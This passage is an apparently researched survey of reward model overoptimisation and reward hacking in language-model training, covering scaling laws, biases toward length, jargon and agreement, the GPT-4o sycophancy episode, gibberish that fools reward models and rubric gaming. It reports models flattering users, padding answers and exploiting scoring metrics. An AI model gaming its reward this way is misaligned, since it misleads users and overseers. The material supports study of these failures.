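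Optimisation usually meets many faces of the feasible region before it reaches the maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on the steepest path, the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance shrinks as optimisation proceeds. Later parts of the path therefore point further away from the proxy's direction, which makes true reward more likely to fall.

To see how often this happens, they generated small environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. For each, they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward to get proxies at various distances. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This shows that the pattern doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, but the percentage is weak evidence of how often it occurs with learned rewards, whose errors don't come from mixing in a random reward.

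The geometry also leads to a rule for when to stop. Suppose an engineer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step that makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction is then safe for every possible true reward if φ + θ is less than 90°. The engineer can check this from the proxy alone, by stopping before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in η) < sin(θ)·‖R‖

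where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy vector after the same removal. For the walker, the right-hand side is 0.71. The gain per metre is 1 in the open and 0.38 along the wall, so the walker stops at the wall.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it missed between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. This is because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle would start to fall, even if most of the others, perhaps including the real one, would have kept rising. Losses were smaller when θ was small.

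The rule would be hard to apply to a large model because the vector η has one entry for every combination of state and action, and for a language model every possible partial text is a state. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating η from samples, which may take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

The engineer also needs an upper limit for the angle θ. The researchers propose estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. But the angle gives every state and action the same weight, whether or not a policy ever reaches them. Experts who judge only ordinary behaviour may find that the model's rewards closely match their judgements and miss the regions where it is badly wrong. If the engineer then sets the limit too low, the rule can in the worst case allow as much damage as unrestricted optimisation.

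## How true reward changes as optimisation goes on

Overoptimisation is easiest to see on a plot of average true reward against the amount of optimisation, such as the number of draws in best-of-n. The true reward usually rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimisation is any optimisation past the peak.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports such a curve with people as the judges. The researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model but several strengths of KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavier optimisation, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Measuring many curves this way takes a lot of human labelling, because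 every point needs its own set of judgements and the differences are often small.

### The gold reward model

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the gold score at every stage, which costs almost nothing.

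As their measure of optimisation they used d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n there is a formula for the divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be a response's position on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For a single draw, u is uniform. For the best of n draws, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this new density, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/n. Best-of-100 is therefore 3.6 nats from the starting policy, and best-of-60,000 is 10.0 nats.

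Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a policy has just two equally likely responses, best-of-n can at most always pick the better one, which puts it log 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the original policy, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, a condition that long answers probably meet but one-word answers don't.

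### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues set the gold reward R to zero for the starting policy and found that these two formulas fitted their results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each set-up, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

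Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βd.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, values chosen only for illustration:

| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
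| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.72 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

The top of the curve is very flat. Going from 100 draws to 1,400 raises true reward by only 0.07, and going on to 60,000 lowers it by only 0.09. True reward would return to its starting value at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws. With a curve like this, best-of-n is unlikely to ruin a model, though it may waste a lot of computation.

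Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from where the last one ended. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 when d = 4.5 (20 nats) and falls back to zero at d = 12.2 (148 nats). Training runs do reach such distances. One of the summarising models from 2020 ended at a KL divergence of 250.

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. They interpret the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward as regressional Goodhart.

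### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, while β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Because β appears in an exponent, a small reduction in it has a large effect. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to 6.4 and raises its height by a quarter.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

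A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. These results don't support the idea that a more capable policy finds the reward model's errors sooner, but they cover only two policy sizes, both small by 2026 standards.

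The KL penalty is the usual precaution, but in reinforcement learning the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, much like ending training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. That fits the theory of the exponential tilt, which is optimal only for the proxy. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the details of training.

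KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

Their formula also makes a prediction about retraining the reward model partway through. If training consists of k rounds, each with a fresh reward model and the same α and β, and the distances add up, then

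R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then comes k times further out and is k times as high, so ten rounds would give ten times the benefit. Growth at that rate can't continue for long. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a gold reward model, found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

### What ten times more data buys

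Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied a simpler quantity, the largest gain in true reward that M comparisons allow within a KL budget of K nats. They found that this gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K).

If the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy picks responses without regard to their quality, two separate limits apply.

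The KL budget sets one of them. For any positive number t, a standard inequality from information theory gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since d = √K, this minimum is linear in d, like the first term, αd, of the best-of-n curve.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, because rewards are independent, give no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, the comparisons give information about roughly 2pM candidates. Even if the rewards of these candidates were known exactly, the best of that many normal draws would be on average no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

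Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses takes at most M comparisons and ranks them all. Picking the top-ranked suitable response within the KL budget then achieves the bound up to a constant factor. The same holds if the comparisons are noisy, though the constant then depends on the noise.

Under this law, more data adds little to the gain. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 3.21 to 3.55, an improvement of 11%, and the next tenfold increase adds 9%. Doubling the gain achieved with 300,000 comparisons would take 300,000⁴ comparisons, or nearly 10²². Ten times more data also raises the justified KL budget by only log 10, or 2.3, nats.

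The theory describes the height of the peak in true reward, but not the fall after it. It assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's true reward given the data. The expected true reward of any policy then equals its expected proxy reward, so further optimisation may stop raising expected true reward but can't lower it. If true reward falls in practice, the trained reward model must estimate it less accurately than the data allow.

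To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot website, paired the responses, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then took 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

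For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. This is good evidence for roughly logarithmic diminishing returns. The square root is less certain, because plain log M has almost the same shape over this range and explained 99.0%. With noise-free labels, statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies. The 11% and 9% above come from the theory and don't apply directly to the fitted curves, which include the constant a, although the increments shrink in the same way.

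Independence is the hardest assumption to accept. Real reward models are useful because comparing two answers reveals something about similar answers, and the theory allows for this only crudely, through p. The rewards weren't normally distributed either, since the gold scores for all four prompts the researchers examined had a longer tail on the low side. The law still fitted, which suggests it doesn't depend much on the exact distribution. But the experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, up to about 8 nats, and didn't train a policy.

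### Methods without a separate reward model

Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, don't train a separate reward model. DPO takes the reward that the exponential tilt implies, β·log(π/π₀) plus a constant, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels, so DPO can fit the policy directly to people's choices, and the policy in effect serves as its own reward model.

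Overoptimisation occurs even when there is no separate reward network to exploit, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings of β. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. With a loose KL constraint, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, whereas the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

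Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The hump is therefore a robust finding, though its exact formula remains uncertain.

A small example from the same paper shows why these methods can go wrong. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains only two comparisons, one in which the first response beat the second and one in which the second beat the first. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy treats those two equally. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets also leave a policy a lot of freedom to favour unjudged responses without raising the loss.

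### Curves with other shapes

True reward often rises and then falls, but an imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possibilities as n grows in best-of-n: the true reward keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then rises. The paper presents a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once.

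As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose a response succeeds only if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The success rate is then 40% for one draw and 61% for three, drops to 5% for 50 draws, and rises to almost 100% for 10,000. The theorem does hold if the true reward, plotted against the proxy score, changes direction at most once. An engineer who sees the true reward fall can't be sure that it will keep falling, though it would be unwise to count on a recovery.

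Averages over many tasks can also hide the curve. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot repeatedly chose among candidate movements. A second simulation, with deliberate errors, scored the candidates, and the original simulator supplied the true outcome. The averages over 60 tasks and three kinds of error showed no sign of overoptimisation. The rate of safe completion rose from 43.8% with 1 candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for error-free scoring.

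In some individual tasks, the true outcome fell sharply. When the robot had to hand over a soda and the scoring misjudged where objects were, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers picked out such tasks because they showed the effect, and each figure comes from only ten attempts. Their count of the robot's decisions on one fixed set of situations is better evidence. Under a rule that accepted only movements predicted to be safe, the robot chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75.

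### What a gold reward model can stand for

A simulator can supply the true outcome of a robot's task, but no simulator exists for the quality of an answer or a story. Most of the true-reward curves for language models therefore use scores from a learned judge, which has errors of its own.

Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

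Comparing a proxy with a gold model also fails to reveal errors that the two share. They may share some because they often have similar architectures and training data. If both overrate long answers, padding answers will raise both scores and look like steady improvement. Finding no overoptimisation with a gold model is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) gives an example of a misleading judge in its comparison of training on real and simulated human preferences. With real preferences, quality rose and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the labels and judged the results, quality did not appear to fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, but human raters disagreed. Yet this GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human raters more often than the noisier simulated raters did. It was probably misleading because it was too consistent.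 People disagree with one another and with themselves, so a reward model trained on their labels is worse. Adding random errors and using a mixture of simulated raters brought the fall back. Gao and colleagues' gold model was also perfectly consistent, so their curves may understate how soon overoptimisation sets in with human labels.

A fall in the gold score is harder to attribute to bias in the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, they had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade a separate set of answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias can't produce this pattern. A judge that is always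 five points too harsh lowers the whole curve by five points, but the peak stays at the same step.

The argument doesn't cover a bias that changes with the policy, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a gold judge that penalises bullet points would give lower and lower scores to a policy that gradually adopts them, even if the answers were getting better.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) rated policies with a gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on stories. In one run, a policy trained against a smaller judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by the end. The gold judge agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs of stories, but people had written all of those stories, and Raychev and colleagues stress that the figure doesn't show whether the judge is reliable on stories written by an optimised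 policy. When they repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge, the results were inconclusive overall.

Human judges avoid the errors of a gold model, but they can be fooled in other ways. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

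## What reward models for text overvalue

Long answers can seem thorough, bulleted answers can seem well organised, and answers that agree with the reader can seem correct, even when they are not. People reward these features to some extent, and reward models trained on people's choices often reward them more. Some reward models also give very high scores to gibberish that no person would mistake for an answer. Fluent answers with these features cause more trouble in practice than gibberish, because language models already write them before optimisation starts.

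### Length, lists and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question with more of that feature. The model then rewrote the result to reduce the feature again, so both versions in a pair were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Three people, four open reward models and three general language models judged each pair.

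The reward models chose the version with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. A strong preference wasn't always an error. The models picked the list in 89.5% of the formatting pairs, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time.

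The researchers then looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters had picked it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had picked it 54.4% of the time. The models were therefore strongly biased toward jargon even though raters had favored it only slightly. A network can detect jargon far more easily than it can check a claim, so the models may have learned to reward jargon in place of the expertise that often comes with it.

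Length is the feature that reward models have been known to overvalue for the longest time. Wang and colleagues review earlier work in which answers grew longer over training and length accounted for much of the apparent improvement. Reward models that grade reasoning step by step also prefer longer steps when the logic is the same. The survey lists an authoritative tone as another feature that raters reward, and notes that a confident invented explanation can earn a higher reward than an admission of uncertainty. Reward models can also favor caution. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) audited trained models and linked some reward features to needless refusals.

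### How a mild preference becomes a habit

A policy can become much more biased than the raters, even if the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly. Suppose two answers differ only in that one uses a list, and raters choose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the list a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. Under the exponential tilt, that bonus multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.64/β).

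With β at 0.1 and a starting policy that uses each feature in 10% of its answers, the figures for lists and jargon are:

| Feature | Raters who choose it | Bonus in score | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 65.5% | 0.64 | about 600 | 99% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 0.18 | about 6 | 39% |

A third of the raters in this example preferred prose, but the policy almost never produces it. The calculation shows only how small a bias is enough to cause this. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so raters may have chosen the answers with lists partly because those answers had better content.

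### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced it from the raters to the policy. Let P be the chance that raters prefer a given agreeing answer to a given answer that corrects the user. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters and data are unlimited, the difference between the two scores is ln(P/(1 − P)). Averaging over all such pairs gives

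mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of correcting answers = average of ln(P/(1 − P))

If the right-hand side is positive, weak optimisation makes agreement more common, by the growth rule.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still score slightly lower on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are each preferred to a correction by 60% of raters. The other 10% endorse something plainly dangerous, and only 1% of raters prefer them. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average score advantage, measured in log-odds, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

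This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the tilt quickly removes the dangerous answers and then favours the remaining agreeable ones. In this example, agreement starts to increase once 1/β passes about 0.1, which is very weak optimisation. At 1/β = 10, a policy that initially agreed half the time would agree 98% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate, and scored them with three open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

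The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The split was similar for all three reward models, so size didn't help within this range.

The researchers then ran best-of-n with a different language model. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is fairly good evidence for the mechanism, because the bias had been measured on a different set of answers. The same language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but comparing one pair of models isn't enough to show that the reward model's bias toward agreement was the cause.

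The measurement has some weaknesses. An instruction to support the user may change an answer's tone as well as its position, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. Agreement also isn't always an error. For example, one of the prompts they show asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Since raters may share the mistake, the researchers conjecture that the bias is worst when raters wrote the prompts themselves. They did not test this, but OpenAI trained a model on such ratings in 2025.

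### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

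According to that account, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a new reward signal can make training favour flattery even if the old signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. If the new signal has weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the correction leads by (1 − w) − 2w, or 1 − 3w. Training therefore favours flattery once w passes one third. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals.

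The thumbs signal was one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the failure in combination with the others. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In its account, OpenAI reports no training runs that leave out one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the reward.

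The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the reward also used, so they are likely to miss the same errors.

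### Critiques that repeat themselves

The model that learned to repeat identical critiques, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), was itself a judge. It compared two answers, wrote a critique and named the better one. It earned 1 point for the right verdict, plus a bonus if its critique sufficiently resembled a human one. GPT-5 mini measured the resemblance as

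F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's points that match a human point, and recall is the share of human points that the model covers. The bonus required an F1 above 0.5.

Repetition can inflate F1 if the measure counts every repeat as a new match. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes four, of which one matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.33. If the model repeats its matching point five more times, recall stays at 0.5, but precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57, so the model earns the bonus without adding new content.

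The paper doesn't establish that the exploit worked this way. The researchers also used a second network, trained to predict the bonus where no human critique existed, and the error may have been in that network. They told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition, which would fix the second network only after that network had learned from the corrected scores.

### Gibberish with high scores

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find meaningless text that would score well with two open reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2. For comparison, the researchers also scored strings of random tokens and GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

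| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Mean score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random strings | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, first search | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish, second search | +43.78 | +14.81 |

The gibberish mixed fragments of several languages with repeated bits of computer code. Depending on the search and the reward model, 93% to 100% of it scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random strings almost never did, so the reward models overrate particular patterns that a random string is very unlikely to contain, rather than unfamiliar text in general.

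Ordinary training would probably not reach these strings. The search had no KL penalty, and it deliberately moved the text outside natural language, a step that normal training lacks. A KL penalty would strongly discourage such gibberish. With the Llama-based model, the best gibberish scores 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. At β = 0.1, moving from such answers to gibberish increases the penalized reward only if it adds less than 263 nats of KL divergence. Over 2,048 tokens, the longest text the search allowed, that is 0.13 nats per token. To stay under that limit, the starting policy would already have to remain within the set of high-scoring gibberish with a probability of about 88% at each token, which no usable chatbot does.

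Even without a penalty, a policy would have to reach the high-scoring gibberish through training. In one of the searches, the researchers truncated the finished gibberish at different lengths and scored each truncated version. Every version of up to 1,792 tokens scored below the average GPT-5 answer, and the score jumped from about 7 to over 30 only at full length. A policy that produced the beginning of such a string would therefore have had little incentive to continue. However, Zhang and colleagues reached high-scoring gibberish with a standard training method and only the scores, so training can get there once a policy has left natural language.

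The result also makes an earlier finding about reward models' tails less reassuring. Kwa and colleagues had searched for extreme scores in an older reward model and found only modest ones. The newer search used different models, so it doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows how much the results can depend on where one searches.

### Judges made from language models

Many developers now have a language model grade answers directly, without training a separate reward model on people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three such judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Shapira and colleagues see their own results as support for feedback that doesn't come from people, since it could avoid inheriting the raters' biases, but the judges' choices suggest that this advantage doesn't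 extend to sycophancy.

The reward models trained on human choices came much closer to the human rate, but they still disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of individual pairs. Random choices would have disagreed on about half. The comparison is also more about praise and eager agreement than false claims, and all three judges date from 2024 or 2025.

A judge can also be right for bad reasons, since a guess between two answers is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that the critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a sound point that the human critic didn't make would count against the judge.

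*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity, sycophancy and self-certification among the judge biases that affect the reward.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is meant to leave less room for a judge's tastes. It lists separate criteria for each prompt, such as naming a drug's main side effect, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested how well this works by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

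Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o mini wrongly credited only about 10% of criteria when it judged the starting policy's medical answers. The rates in the table are much higher because they cover only criteria that had just changed from unmet to met during training. Part of that difference may be noise, since an inconsistent judge can also produce such changes. Constant noise wouldn't explain the rise in the rates, though, which was about as large with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each setting had only one training run.

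The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. In a third of the cases, a criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer that left one out. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a passage on the right topic that didn't make the required point. Using a stronger judge therefore greatly reduces these errors and doesn't seem to introduce new kinds.

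Better judging did not stop models from learning to write answers that did well on the rubrics but were rated worse in other ways. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

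The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Over training, the answers met more of the content criteria (up from 27.6% to 42.5%), but the share they met of the criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and they did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics.

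The verdict without rubrics also comes from language models, so it could be wrong too. These judges usually favor long answers, but here they favored the shorter ones, so a shared bias towards length is unlikely to explain the result. However, they were instructed to rate conciseness, which may have pushed them towards shorter answers.

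## Definitions and kinds of reward hacking

Many researchers would say that the model trained on medical rubrics hacked its reward, but they disagree on how broadly the term applies. Under one formal definition, practically every imperfect reward can be hacked. Under another, hacking occurs only if the trained policy is worse than a chosen reference policy.

### Two policies in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

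J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition doesn't require that training would ever make this move.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because it never ranks cleaning fewer rooms above cleaning more.

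The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Three policies are enough to see why:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

The two rewards never rank two of these policies in opposite orders. If the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads but does nothing on tails, it earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. Switching from cleaning the kitchen to this coin-toss policy raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.5.

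The same argument applies to almost any proxy. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have the same best policy and the same worst policy, and score every policy from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) under each reward. A random mixture that picks the best policy 45% of the time and the worst policy otherwise scores 0.45 under both. If another policy scores 0.3 under one reward and 0.6 under the other, it is worse than the mixture under the first and better under the second. The argument fails only if every policy has the same score under both rewards, which makes them equivalent, or if one of the rewards is trivial and gives every policy the same score.

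A robot that tosses a coin once has to remember the result, but Skalse and colleagues proved the same theorem for policies without memory by treating each reward as a direction. If the proxy and the true reward are even 1° apart, a small step can make an angle of 89.5° with the proxy and 90.5° with the true reward. If both reward vectors have length 1, each unit of distance along that step adds about 0.009 to the proxy reward and subtracts about 0.009 from the true reward. Allowing only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that rarely act at random, doesn't prevent this, because small steps in every direction remain possible. A finite list of policies, however, always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two of the policies behave differently.

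Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, since a loss of 0.009 counts as much as a collapse. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts excellent policies that the proxy underrates, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Since almost every learned reward is hackable in this sense, the label doesn't help an engineer choose between two reward models.

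### Worse than a reference policy

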